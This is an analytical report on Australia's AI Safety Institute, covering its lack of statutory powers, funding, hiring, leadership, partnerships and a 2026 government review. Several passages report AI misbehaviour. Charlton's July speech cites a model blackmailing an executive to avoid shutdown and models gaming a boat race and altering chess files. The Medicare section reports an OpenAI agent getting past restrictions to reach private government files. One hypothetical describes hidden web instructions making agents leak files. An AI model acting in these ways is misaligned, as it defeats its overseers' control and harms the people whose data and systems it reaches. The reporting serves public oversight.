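Only one of the four teams tests models. But in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in Sydney in July 2026, Charlton said the government was building "a national testing capability" and not a think tank. Both descriptions can be right, because the teams may differ in size, and officials had planned in November to prioritise hiring technical experts. Still, a large part of the Institute's work is getting information to the people who can use it.

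### No powers and no public advice desk

The Institute is a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division. No act of parliament gives it powers, so it cannot demand a copy of a model, make a developer answer questions or delay a release. It also cannot order a regulator to act on its findings.

The Institute is also easier to change because it has no statute. A government can usually rename, shrink or merge a branch of a department without asking parliament. Ministers had already dropped the AI advisory body, even though it too had been included in a budget.

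The Institute also does not advise the public, so the owner of a small accounting firm cannot ask it whether an AI agent is safe to use with clients' records. Officials left public advice to the National AI Centre because it already had the networks and communication platforms to reach people efficiently and consistently.

If the evaluators found that hidden instructions on a web page can trick AI agents into leaking confidential files, the Institute would explain the weakness to the Centre, which could then write a guide on which files businesses should keep away from their agents. This division of work seems sensible, since skilled model testers don't always write well for businesses. It also means most businesses will hear about the Institute's work from the Centre, whose job is to promote AI.

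The Institute can publish under its own name too. In November, Ayres and Charlton promised research for "industry, academia and the Australian people", but in the plan a week later, the government mentioned only industry and academia. The omission may just be loose drafting, though it fits the decision to let the Centre speak to the public.

### An invented case: dangerous medical advice

In a hypothetical case, the evaluation team tests a popular chatbot from an American developer. The team finds that in about one conversation in 50, the chatbot tells people who have missed a dose of a blood thinner to double the next one, which could cause serious bleeding.

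Officials attached a description of the Institute's workflows to the February submission, but the department left it out of the released papers. The exact order of the steps is therefore uncertain, though the teams' duties suggest what would happen.

The evaluators would first repeat the test and record which questions produce the bad answer. The Regulatory Engagement team would then decide which agencies to tell. The obvious one is the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the medicines regulator, which also oversees AI in medical device software. The team would probably tell the health department and the consumer regulator too. The Emerging AI Risks team could look for reports of patients who had followed the advice, and the Risk Advisory team could explain to health agencies how to use such chatbots more safely. The National AI Centre could pass the warning to businesses, such as a pharmacy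 chain building its own service on the same model.

Someone would also tell the developer, which might well be the quickest solution because the developer could correct the chatbot without waiting for an Australian agency to decide whether it had broken a law. The Institute has agreements to work with some frontier developers on safety, but it could not make this developer change anything.

If the developer refused, the TGA might lack jurisdiction to act. Under Australian law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended purpose. The developer could say that it sells a general-purpose chatbot and warns users not to rely on it for medical advice. The TGA would have a stronger case against the pharmacy chain if the chain sold its version as a tool for managing medicines.

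The consumer regulator could act if the developer had advertised the chatbot as a reliable source of health advice. Its case would be harder to make if there were no such advertising and the terms of use carried a clear warning. The Therapeutic Goods Administration and the consumer regulator could each reasonably think the other should act first.

Henry Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, doubts that coordination will be easy. When ministers published their joint priorities for AI safety in July 2026, he wrote that talk of priorities and ministerial cooperation was "doing a lot of heavy lifting". The new Office of AI could help settle which agency should take a case, but neither it nor the Institute can give a regulator powers the law does not provide.

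If no existing law fits, regulators are supposed to report the gap to the Institute, which in this case would have given them the original warning. The Institute could then advise ministers to change the law, but that could take months or years, and the chatbot would keep giving the same advice in the meantime. When the government published the plan, it was already reviewing how the law deals with AI in healthcare, so there would at least be people ready to work on the problem.

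The process could also stall over evidence. The evaluators have a test result, but a regulator may want to know whether anyone has been hurt before it investigates, especially if it has many other cases. The Institute could record the delay and raise it with ministers. This would create some pressure to act, since a minister would not want to explain later why nobody acted on a written warning.

The patients might not hear from the Institute. The TGA and the health department would each decide whether to issue a public warning.

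The case also assumes the Institute found the error early enough. hey.paris asked whether it would test models before their release in Australia or only after developers launched them worldwide. Testing after a launch would be "less prevention than documentation", but it could still help here, because people would keep asking the chatbot about their medicines. The regulator the government proposed in November 2026 might not help, because the obligations White lists focus on security and might not cover bad medical advice.

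### Frontier AI or everyday harms

By March 2026, three groups were competing to shape the Institute's future, according to Crikey's *Australia is Getting an AI Safety Institute* (2026). Crikey asked whether the Institute should focus on future risks, present dangers or cooperation with its foreign counterparts. Cooperation can help with either of the first two, so the harder choice is between future risks and present dangers.

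Alexander Saeri wanted the Institute to concentrate on frontier AI and asked for a mission statement that said so. Michael Noetel said that other parts of government already dealt with current risks and with promoting AI. That is a good reason for the Institute to leave other harms to them, because Australia has regulators for unsafe products, misleading advertising and online abuse, but none responsible for finding out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

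Other parts of government have some responsibility for frontier risks, though. In the plan, the government made the Department of Home Affairs responsible for national security policy on AI and expected it to work with police and intelligence agencies on the most serious risks. It also gave national security agencies the job of working with foreign partners on the prospect of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Those agencies still need people who can test a frontier model, and the Institute can supply them.

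A narrow mission might also help with hiring. Cyber Daily reported on a survey about what would attract people to jobs at the Institute. Respondents chose international connections most often (67.9%), and another major attraction was a clear mission to identify catastrophic risks and a mandate to deal with them.

The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* recommends an even narrower mission, limited to national security evaluations. The centre, a research institute at the University of Sydney, is interested in how Australia can keep its access to American frontier models. The paper lists this mission as one way to strengthen Australia's position in negotiations, along with supplying gallium and hosting data centres. On this view, American partners would value Australia more if it did useful security testing. Investigating biased recruitment software as well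 might be useful to Australians, but it would do little to strengthen their country's negotiating position.

People who want a broader institute start from harms that Australians already suffer. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026), a law professor at the University of Sydney, listed apps that make fake nude images, more sophisticated scams, voice cloning, and chatbots that had isolated teenagers and encouraged harm. She also warned about frontier risks, including AI agents that nobody yet knows how to control. Her position therefore partly overlaps with Saeri's, but she would not want the Institute to neglect one set of problems for the other.

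Another, more practical reply to Noetel is that a regulator may be legally responsible for a harm but have no one who understands the AI system that caused it. Regulators that each hire their own specialists will compete for the same few people, whereas a central team can help them all. Everyday harms are also easier to measure than catastrophes that have not happened, so the Institute would have a better chance of finding out whether its advice on them worked.

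Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who had earlier called for an institute, told ABC News (2026) that the Institute would have to choose its focus carefully. He thought the big challenge was giving meaningful advice with the funding it had.

The government chose to include both kinds of danger. In his July speech, Charlton described two "horizons". The near one includes children's apps, medical devices, workplace surveillance and automated welfare decisions. The other includes biological risks, systems that act with little supervision, chatbots that influence millions of people, and misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. He said good policy keeps both in view "without letting either one crowd out the other".

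That is reasonable advice for a whole government with many agencies, but it does not help one small branch decide what to test next. Charlton gave more guidance when he described near-term problems as work for consumer protection and regulation, and presented the Institute as the body that would help the government understand frontier AI. The two research projects he described, on interacting AI agents and on alignment, also deal mainly with advanced systems. But according to Weatherall, Kate Conroy, the Institute's head, said at the same forum that she also planned to deal with immediate harms, particularly those affecting the most marginalised and vulnerable people.

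In *About us*, Australia's AI Safety Institute describes something close to a compromise. It monitors new capabilities "with a focus on advanced and frontier AI models", and also monitors how AI affects families, communities and businesses. Monitoring can cover a wide range with fairly few resources, because much of the information comes from regulators and other experts. Testing takes more resources and focuses more clearly on advanced systems. This testing work is close to what Saeri asked for, although he did not get the mission statement he wanted.

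This compromise will be hard to keep if a chatbot scandal breaks while the evaluators are busy with a new frontier model. The minister will probably want answers about the scandal first, and the Institute has no statute that would let it refuse.

In *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, the journalist Cam Wilson also mentioned the risk that Australia might miss out on AI's promised benefits. The department already has staff working to prevent that, which is one reason some critics doubt that the Institute can be independent.

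### Whether a branch of the department can be frank

Ayres presented the Institute's position "in the heart of government" as normal for a body that would help protect Australians. Critics worry because the department also promotes AI. Greg Sadler had told senators in 2024 that adoption competed with safety, and Wilson described the Institute as a body inside government with "no real powers". Senators asked about the Institute's structure and governance on 4 December 2025, two days after the plan came out, according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025).

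Managers can influence which models the evaluators test, how they word a warning and when they send it, without ordering them to hide a result. The head of the Technology and Digital Policy Division cleared both of the released submissions about the Institute. If the Institute's findings reach ministers in the same way, they will pass through an official who is also responsible for other policies. A finding that a widely used model was unsafe would be awkward for colleagues who were encouraging businesses to use it.

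In November, officials noted that the Institute's staff would have to follow the public service's rules on security and conflicts of interest. Those rules should stop an evaluator from secretly holding shares in a company whose model is being tested, but they do much less to protect evaluators from pressure by a department that wants its own adoption policy to succeed.

Ayres answered the criticism at a Senate estimates hearing in June 2026. He said he had "no apprehensions" about the department's ability to give him "frank and fearless advice", Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*. He also said the government was setting up the Institute much like its British and Canadian counterparts, which are also inside government departments.

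The British example partly supports him, because it shows that an institute inside a ministry can publish alarming results. Britain's institute belongs to a ministry that also wants people to adopt AI, yet it published its finding that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. But outsiders can judge the British institute's frankness because they can read its evaluations, and Australia would have to copy that practice as well as the institute's position within a ministry.

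Ayres was also talking about advice he would receive himself. Australian public servants are supposed to give ministers "frank and fearless advice" in private. Even if he receives it, the public might be unable to check it, because the department can black out such advice, as it did in its papers about the Institute.

The Institute could address much of the critics' worry by firmly committing to release its test methods and results by a set date, except for details that would help an attacker. The government promised in the plan that the Institute would operate with "transparency" and publish safety research, but did not set such a rule.

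Because the Institute is inside the department, its staff can brief a minister quickly and have a direct route to the intelligence agencies. An outside body might have to negotiate for both. The Business Council had nevertheless wanted an institute with independence guaranteed by statute. That would have required an act of parliament, and the government had just decided against a dedicated AI law.

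## Budget, recruitment and leadership

Ayres promised in November 2025 that the Institute would be "funded to do its job properly". In the mid-year budget update that December, the government gave it A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *2025–2026 Additional Estimates*.

Other sources give slightly different totals. ABC News and Dudley-Nicholson used A$29.9 million and Weatherall used A$29.4 million, but officials gave both senators and Charlton a figure of A$29.8 million. iTnews made a much larger error in *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m*, reporting that the Institute would get almost A$30 million a year for four years, when that is the total for all four. If that were correct, the Institute's income would have fallen by nearly three-quarters in 2029–30.

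The true average is A$7.45 million a year, but the money is not spread evenly. According to Dudley-Nicholson, the Institute got A$3.5 million for its first financial year, which ended on 30 June 2026. That leaves about A$26.3 million for the next three years, or nearly A$8.8 million a year. The permanent funding that follows, at A$7.9 million a year, is therefore about 10% lower, and inflation will reduce its value further. Some of the earlier money presumably pays for computer systems that the Institute has to set up only once. But testing takes a lot of computing power, and the Institute may well need more in 2029 than in 2026.

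Because the funding is permanent, the Institute can at least continue after the first four years without a new budget decision. A researcher considering leaving a secure job might care about that as much as about the amount of funding.

In the same update, the government allocated A$225.2 million over four years to the public service's use of AI, mostly for a platform called GovAI. That is over seven times the Institute's total, though A$137.9 million of the public service money depends on the results of early work. The Institute's funding was closer to the A$24 million that the government gave a struggling paper mill at Boyer, in Tasmania.

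### Funding in other countries

On the day of the announcement, Australians for AI Safety put the British institute's budget at £66 million a year. Dudley-Nicholson gave it as A$120 million in June 2026. At the November 2025 exchange rate of about two Australian dollars to the pound, £66 million was closer to A$130 million. Weatherall reports that Britain allocated around A$460 million in its 2025 spending review, but does not say for how many years. Over four years that would be A$115 million a year, which roughly agrees with the other two figures.

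The currency of the Canadian figure is less clear. Dudley-Nicholson gives it as $50 million over five years without specifying the currency, and Weatherall gives it as around A$50 million. Canada announced the money in Canadian dollars in April 2024, but C$50 million is about A$50 million to A$55 million, so the institute gets A$10 million or A$11 million a year either way. Weatherall puts the Singaporean institute's annual funding at around A$11 million.

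FedScoop reports that the US centre received US$10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. This is less than might be expected given the country's place in the AI industry.

| Country | Reported funding | Approximate A$ a year | Compared with Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 | 7.5 million | – |
| Canada | 50 million over five years, announced April 2024 | 10–11 million | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
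| Singapore | About A$11 million a year, reported July 2026 | 11 million | 1.5 times |
| United States | US$10 million in fiscal 2026 | 15 million | 2 times |
| Britain | £66 million a year, reported November 2025 | 120–130 million | 16 to 17 times |

Australia spends the least in total of the five countries, and Britain spends far more than the others. Per resident, Australia spends about 27 cents a year on its institute, almost the same as Canada, while Britain and Singapore each spend around A$1.75. Spending per resident is a fair way to judge whether a country is doing its share, but it is a poor guide to what an institute can do, because testing a frontier model costs about the same in a small country as in a large one.

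Other countries' institutes may also be short of money. Jay Obernolte, an American congressman, has a bill that would double the US centre's funding to US$20 million a year, but FedScoop reports that he thinks it will need closer to US$100 million. Weatherall notes that OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, far more than even the British budget.

### The case for more money

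Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, published a proposal to give the Institute up to A$100 million a year on 30 April 2026, shortly before the federal budget. She called the sum "a rounding error" in a budget of A$735 billion. It would have been about 13 times the Institute's current average annual funding and close to that of the British institute.

Chaney's main example was Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that the British institute had tested early. She argued that Britain got this access because it funded its institute so well, and that Australia "had no such opportunity". She had spoken to frontier developers and found that they greatly respected the British team.

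Money is probably only part of the explanation. The British had been building their team since 2023, which gave developers time to learn that it did useful work. The American centre has testing agreements with five leading developers on a budget only about twice Australia's, but most of those companies are American and have strong reasons to stay on good terms with their own government. Australia has less influence over them, so it has to offer them something they want, such as skilled testers, who are expensive. Chaney's argument is therefore more convincing for Australia than for the United States.

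She also argued that officials who don't understand the technology might be too cautious and "inadvertently crush a huge industry", whereas an expert institute could help them write effective and proportionate rules. This is a good reason to have technical staff in government, and it might appeal to people who don't worry much about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show how many staff the government needs.

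Chaney did not explain how she arrived at A$100 million. Comparing it with the whole federal budget shows that Australia could afford it, but does not show what the extra A$90 million or so a year would buy. The Institute would also have had trouble spending that much at first, because it had hardly any staff when she wrote. A smaller increase that grew with the team would have been easier to defend.

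The government's budget of 12 May (Pocock, 2026) does not seem to have changed the Institute's funding, and Dudley-Nicholson was still reporting the original total in June. In July, Weatherall asked whether that funding was enough and wrote that people at that month's AI Safety Forum had strongly supported a much larger budget. The government had committed money to other science in May, including another A$387.4 million over four years for CSIRO. Its next regular chance to change the Institute's funding is the mid-year budget update due in December 2026.

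At Senate estimates on 2 June, David Pocock asked why the Institute had so little money compared with its British and Canadian counterparts. He said the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI, and thought people had valid concerns about AI's effects on democracy, society and jobs. The Institute became operational the same day, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*.

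Ayres replied that the Institute had received "substantial investment" and was only one element of the National AI Plan. He said its capability would "evolve over time" and that it would "get stronger and better". He compared it with the British and Canadian institutes on their place inside government departments, not on their budgets. He could reasonably have argued that its budget was comparable to that of Canada's institute, which spends only about a third to a half more, but not to that of Britain's.

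Ayres may be right that the Institute will improve as its staff gain experience. But he did not promise more money, and under the current plan the Institute's funding falls in 2029–30.

### Hiring the first staff

The department started advertising jobs at the Institute in December 2025. The general manager would be a Senior Executive Service Band 1 officer, the lowest of the three senior executive grades. Officers at this level negotiate their own pay. *Join the Founding Team* (Freeman, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), a Good Ancestors guide for applicants, estimated the pay at between A$250,000 and A$350,000. Applications closed on 1 February 2026.

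In the advertisement, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources made the general manager responsible for setting up the Institute and for its results. The manager would lead technical and policy staff, advise ministers and regulators, and build "strong and robust working relationships" with AI developers in Australia and overseas. The department wanted someone with "deep familiarity" with frontier AI and safety research who could also deal with the intelligence agencies. It would accept degrees in subjects from computer science to law and public policy, and welcomed applicants from industry, startups and universities.

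The head of AI safety research and testing, a more technical role, would run the testing programme day to day, design ways to measure the safety of frontier models, and lead Australia's part in joint tests with other countries. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked for experience in designing evaluations for frontier models and leading ambitious research teams, which it expected to find in people with about five years of rigorous empirical research. It would also consider people who were not computer scientists but had done relevant work in fields such as psychometrics, cognitive science and cyber security.

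The research post was at Executive Level 2, the grade just below the senior executives, and paid A$180,000 to A$200,000. The department also advertised several jobs for research scientists and engineers at A$122,000 to A$173,000, and for risk specialists at A$99,000 to A$130,000. Applications for all of these closed on 18 January.

Applicants had to be Australian citizens, which ruled out many foreign specialists already working at Australian universities. The general manager also needed a security clearance. Staff could work from anywhere in Australia. The department could keep suitable candidates on a list for up to 18 months and offer them similar jobs.

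Freeman and colleagues warned that Australia had fewer suitable people than readers might think, and that global technology companies and international nonprofits were already competing for them. They therefore urged citizens with relevant skills to apply even if they did not meet every criterion. Australians for AI Safety ran two online events for applicants, one timed for people in the United States and Asia and the other for people in Britain and Europe. Good Ancestors offered help with anything that might stop a good candidate from applying, including the cost and trouble of moving back to Australia. The charity did this recruiting work unpaid and said it had no formal relationship with the Institute.

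Good Ancestors had also surveyed 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy about what would attract them or people like them to the Institute. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that 90% considered an overly bureaucratic culture a deal-breaker. More than half said the same of a budget below A$10 million a year. The government's funding averages less than that, and probably will continue to.

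People can call something a deal-breaker in a survey and still accept an interesting job, and many respondents may never have planned to apply, so these answers don't show that half of all good candidates stayed away. The answer about bureaucracy is probably more useful to the department, which can speed up some approvals without asking the Treasury for money, though it must still follow public service rules on hiring, security and buying computer systems.

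Most of the professionals surveyed did not favour the narrow mission Alexander Saeri wanted. When Good Ancestors asked what the Institute should focus on, 58.2% chose both catastrophic frontier risks and broader problems such as privacy and bias, 30.6% chose only catastrophic risks, and 11.2% chose only the broader problems. Several respondents saw Australia's position as a middle power as an advantage. One thought the country could host discussions between governments that neither the United States nor China could. Another suggested that Australia use its expertise in quarantine and agricultural disease to design tests for AI systems that might help create biological weapons.

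Hiring took longer than officials had hoped. In the November 2025 submission, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources planned to start bringing in staff in December and to have its own testing of frontier models running by 30 April 2026. It expected the summer holidays to cause delays. The general manager did not start until May 2026.

Ministers have not given a clear staff number. When Sabra Lane asked Ayres in November how many people would work at the Institute, he talked about its funding and location instead. The unredacted parts of the released submissions contain no figure either. The advertisements covered at least eight jobs, counting each listing of "multiple positions" as two.

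If each employee cost A$250,000 a year, including superannuation, equipment and office space, the budget of A$7.9 million would pay for just over 30 people. That would leave nothing for computing power, so the real limit on staff is probably lower. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, so the Australian one will have to choose its tests carefully or share the work with others.

### Kate Conroy and the research staff

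The government did not announce who would lead the Institute. In May 2026, ABC News learned from two people who were not authorised to speak publicly that Kate Conroy had started as general manager earlier that month. The department confirmed this, but gave her title as general manager of AI governance and said her team was "working to establish" the Institute. In February, an acting general manager of AI governance was a contact for the submission to Charlton, so Conroy seems to have taken over an existing post.

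At Senate estimates, Pocock asked why there had been no announcement. The reason may be that departments rarely issue a press release when they appoint the head of a branch. But few branches have had two ministers announce them at a press conference, and the government, which had presented this one as a way to give Australians confidence in AI, could easily have told them who was in charge.

Conroy was not on the list of officials at the hearing either. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026) lists the acting head of her division and two executives from the National AI Centre. It also lists several general managers from other parts of the department, so her rank does not explain her absence.

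Conroy is a philosopher who has spent much of her career working on the use of AI by governments and armed forces. According to a biography on the website of ASPI, a defence think tank, she studied the philosophy and psychology of statistics at the University of Melbourne and completed a PhD in philosophy at Rutgers University. She was later chief scientist of a defence research centre for autonomous systems and lead author of a report on a method for ethical AI in defence.

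She then advised the Queensland government on AI safety and assurance, and worked on a method for assessing the risks of AI in government. She was also the lead contributor to a framework for checking government AI systems, which ABC News says became the national standard in 2024.

At the Royal Australian Air Force, Conroy worked on the first AI system to run live in one of its aircraft, the Poseidon P-8A. She described the system as "a helper, not a decider", because it gave the crew information and left the decisions to them. In a 2022 paper, she had warned that armed forces could turn their people into "bad apples" by handing more decisions in war to AI. Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute* also mentions her work on who is morally responsible when military teams of humans and AI harm civilians. She has kept her Air Force role as a reservist.

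Michael Noetel had said in November that the Institute needed a leader who focused on the safety of frontier AI and had credibility in Silicon Valley. Conroy's public record does not clearly meet either criterion. Her best-known work is about how organisations should use AI responsibly rather than what the newest general-purpose models can do. ABC News reported that she had worked mainly with government and as an academic outside the military. The journalist Cam Wilson called her "very qualified", but thought that choosing her over someone from industry or with "real technical expertise" signalled what the government wanted from the role, though he did not say what that was.

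Noetel chose his criteria because the leader would have to persuade scarce specialists to join and negotiate with companies that were not obliged to give the Institute access to their models. The department evidently agreed in part, since it had also asked for familiarity with frontier AI and had made relationships with developers part of the job.

But he set out these criteria months before the appointment, so he was not judging Conroy. The criteria also cover only part of what the department needed. Most of the Institute's work is getting evidence to agencies and regulators that can act on it, and Conroy had written rules that governments adopted, which is rare among AI researchers. Her defence work should also help her deal with the intelligence agencies, and her research on how people misread statistics may help her spot weak evaluations. A former Silicon Valley researcher might have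 got access to models more quickly but struggled to get a regulator to use the results.

The general manager also has less need to be a technical specialist if her staff are. In his July speech, Charlton said the team included experts who had worked at the British institute and at Google DeepMind, but he did not name them or say how many there were. Even a few such people could help address Noetel's concerns, because they would know how developers work and what a good evaluation looks like.

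Charlton also announced that Professor Paul Salmon would start that month as the Institute's Safety Science Research Lead. Salmon, who had signed the campaign's 2025 open letter, works on human factors, the study of how people, machines and organisations interact and why accidents happen. This expertise is useful because the Institute has to consider AI in hospitals, workplaces and aircraft as well as in a laboratory, but it is different from testing frontier models. Salmon's title also differs from the one the department had advertised, and Charlton did not say who, if anyone, had become head of AI safety research and testing.

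## First tests, foreign partners and the planned regulator in 2026

When ministers announced the Institute in November 2025, they expected it to be running by early 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025). Officials planned for it to begin its own tests of frontier models by 30 April. The Institute became operational on 2 June, after both targets had passed.

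A delay of a month or two matters little if the tests are good, but it is hard to tell whether they are. In his July speech to the AI Safety Forum in Sydney, Charlton said the Institute had started testing frontier models "in its first month of operations" and was "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI". He did not name a model or a developer, or report a result. He also said the Institute was testing "with technical partners", whereas officials had planned for it to run its own tests. The Institute has in-house specialists, and lists the Australian Signals Directorate (the electronic intelligence and cyber security agency) and CSIRO among its technical partners. The June tests could have been anything from a full evaluation to a few trial runs on someone else's equipment. By contrast, when the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, it published how many attempts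 the model was given and how far it got in each.

### Joint tests and agreements

Australia has a longer record in the international network's joint tests, in which several countries test AI systems together and compare their methods. If two teams get different scores for the same model, at least one team's method has a problem, which neither might have noticed alone. The tests are therefore mostly about how to measure AI systems, and are less useful to a minister who wants to know whether a particular model is safe.

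The exercises that Australia's AI Safety Institute lists had three aims: to improve how countries test foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses), to check how AI works across languages, and to assess the risk of AI agents leaking data, committing fraud or helping with cyber attacks. Language matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The Institute includes reports on the exercises among its publications, but its summary gives the aims without scores. It credits the expertise to Australian researchers, who came from outside organisations in the agent tests, so the exercises are limited evidence of what the Institute's own team can do.

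In May 2026, shortly before the Institute opened, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. Charlton said the agreements gave the Institute access to shared testing methods, expertise and "shared intelligence" on the risks of advanced systems. He called the British institute the global leader and expected its experience to "flow directly into ours". He also cited the British research agenda of May 2025, whose priorities were cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can help or harm), autonomous systems, influence on people, and societal resilience. The Australian Institute's job advertisements cover similar topics.

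The agreements could save a small team a lot of work. Britain spent years learning how to build realistic tests, and Australia could copy those tests instead of starting from scratch. But Charlton did not say that the agreements give Australia access to any models. The British institute gets early access through its own arrangements with developers, who might not want it to share their models. He also did not mention a similar agreement with the American centre.

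Australia's AI Safety Institute depends more on developers for access to models. It says it works on safety and security "under memorandums of understanding with frontier AI labs". These memorandums set out how two parties intend to cooperate, and usually create no legal duties. In describing this work, the Institute does not name the labs, date the memorandums or explain what access they give. A lab might let evaluators test an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, or it might only agree to answer questions about a model that anyone can already buy.

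### Research on interacting agents and on oversight

The Institute is also working with the Gradient Institute to study what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared the problem to city traffic, which can gridlock even when every driver follows the rules.

Suppose a bakery's ordering agent misreads a supplier's message, concludes that flour is running short and orders twice as much as usual. Other bakeries' agents notice and do the same, causing a real shortage. Each agent did roughly what its owner wanted, and no single bakery could see the whole chain of events. A false message planted by an attacker could spread in the same way, which the researchers are also studying.

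The risks of interacting AI agents are a sensible topic for a small institute. Most evaluations test one model at a time, so they can miss failures that appear only when agents interact, and research on these failures doesn't necessarily require early access to the newest models. In July the two organisations were still developing a framework to help researchers and policymakers understand these risks. Charlton expected the framework to form a basis for later testing.

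CSIRO leads the second project, with support from the Institute and British partners. The project is about how people can oversee and verify the work of capable AI systems "at scale". For example, an AI agent might write a hospital's new booking system overnight, while a team of programmers would need months to read every line. The hospital could check a sample, run automated tests or have another AI system review the code, but it would then need to know how far to trust each check.

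Charlton expected results from this project before the end of 2026. He described it as one of the Institute's two important projects, though CSIRO seems to be doing most of the work.

### Two speeches in July

Charlton also signalled tougher rules in his speech. The government had dropped the mandatory guardrails in 2025 and was relying on existing laws. Charlton still wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, but now said the government would strengthen those laws where necessary with "new powers and tougher enforcement". Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a summary dated 10 July, highlighted this part of the speech.

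Charlton argued that safety rules hinder innovation less than people think, because Australians will not use AI they do not trust. He supported his case for urgency with examples of AI systems misbehaving in tests. In 2016 an OpenAI system trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. In 2025 a leading model that was losing at chess altered the files storing the pieces' positions. In another test that year, a model managing a fictional company's email tried to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down in 96% of trials.

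Charlton added that the blackmail case was an engineered simulation and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. He said the time to act was while AI systems' unintended behaviour was "still confined to the testing lab". Unintended behaviour had already occurred outside the lab a few weeks before he spoke, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had not yet told the government when he spoke.

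In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese promised to put national AI standards into law. He created the Office of AI in his department to coordinate their design. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* (2026) quotes his warning against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". He planned to seek state and territory leaders' agreement in August and introduce legislation in early 2027.

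At this stage the standards had little to do with the safety of frontier models. Albanese and colleagues presented them as building on the government's existing expectations for data centres. According to White & Case, operators of large data centres would have to pay for new power supplies and grid connections, generate at least as much energy as they used, and minimise water use. Albanese also promised that AI companies could not train on Australian creative works without the artist's control. But according to *Australia is changing course on AI* (Kuang, 2026), he said he did not want "to try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk" because that could drive investment away.

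Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. White & Case told clients that the government had reversed its earlier, mostly voluntary approach and concluded that AI needed its own regulation. Matulionyte, an associate professor of law at Macquarie University, wrote in *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?* (2026) that the government had again chosen softer standards and coordination over hard rules such as the mandatory guardrails. She also called it an overstatement to say that Australia would be the first country to bring AI issues into a single national framework, since the European Union had passed its AI Act in 2024.

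Both readings are defensible. The duties for data centres would be binding, so White & Case were right that the voluntary approach was ending. But Albanese had not proposed any duty to test frontier models or report incidents, and the guardrails debate had largely been about such duties.

The Greens senator David Shoebridge complained that the Office of AI had no statutory powers and was only "a single door" in the prime minister's office. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, thought it would add bureaucracy and slow AI adoption. Others were friendlier. Kuang reports that Geoff Webb, an AI researcher at Monash University, called the office an important initiative, and that Johanna Weaver of the Tech Policy Design Institute wanted the government to follow up quickly with hard decisions. Anthropic said it respected the announcement and would take its responsibilities seriously.

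Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia's AI complacency* accused Albanese of offering "feelgood sentiments in place of credible policy". Its main example was cyber security, where it argued that AI was creating "huge vulnerabilities" for Australia that his speech had not dealt with.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June, sixteen days after the Institute opened, an OpenAI agent researching health statistics entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's universal health insurance scheme. The agent got around restrictions and reached a section that held private files. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), the agent was a prototype that OpenAI was still training. White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, calls the incident the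 first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister's media release, in which the government said the agent had infiltrated "government websites", including the portal. Albanese called the incident completely unacceptable but described its direct implications as minor.

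OpenAI did not tell the government about the breach until 10 September, 84 days after it happened, and did so by emailing a generic inbox that staff checked only once a day. Albanese disclosed the breach to the public about two weeks later, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and announced an investigation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

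The government learned of the breach only when OpenAI chose to tell it. The Institute should have been an obvious contact for the company, since it was a government team with technical staff and part of its job was to build relationships with frontier labs. Either OpenAI had a memorandum with the Institute and still gave no prompt warning, or the Institute had no arrangement with one of the most important developers in the world.

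Better testing by the Institute would probably not have prevented the breach. Evaluators usually test models that are finished or nearly finished, but this agent was still in training. The safeguards that failed were OpenAI's, and the Australian government had no right to inspect them.

OpenAI apologised in September for the breach and its slow response. In early October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on AI, where Anthropic also appeared, and described new internal measures against rogue agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). By then the breach had strengthened Albanese's argument for safeguards. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, reported that experts wanted stronger regulation.

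### What the review recommended

The investigation was a rapid review inside government. The prime minister's department ran it, according to Bot Mutiny. The Institute, which had opened only months earlier, took part along with the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Services Australia, the agency whose portal the agent had entered. Several of these bodies were reviewing arrangements they were responsible for, so the review was not an independent inquiry.

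On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not release the report or its findings, and Albanese suggested this was because of national security. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report showed that Australia already had "really good cybersecurity protections". That is hard to reconcile with Pearlman's article, which says the breach exposed a series of gaps in Australia's cyber defences, and the public cannot check Marles's claim against the report.

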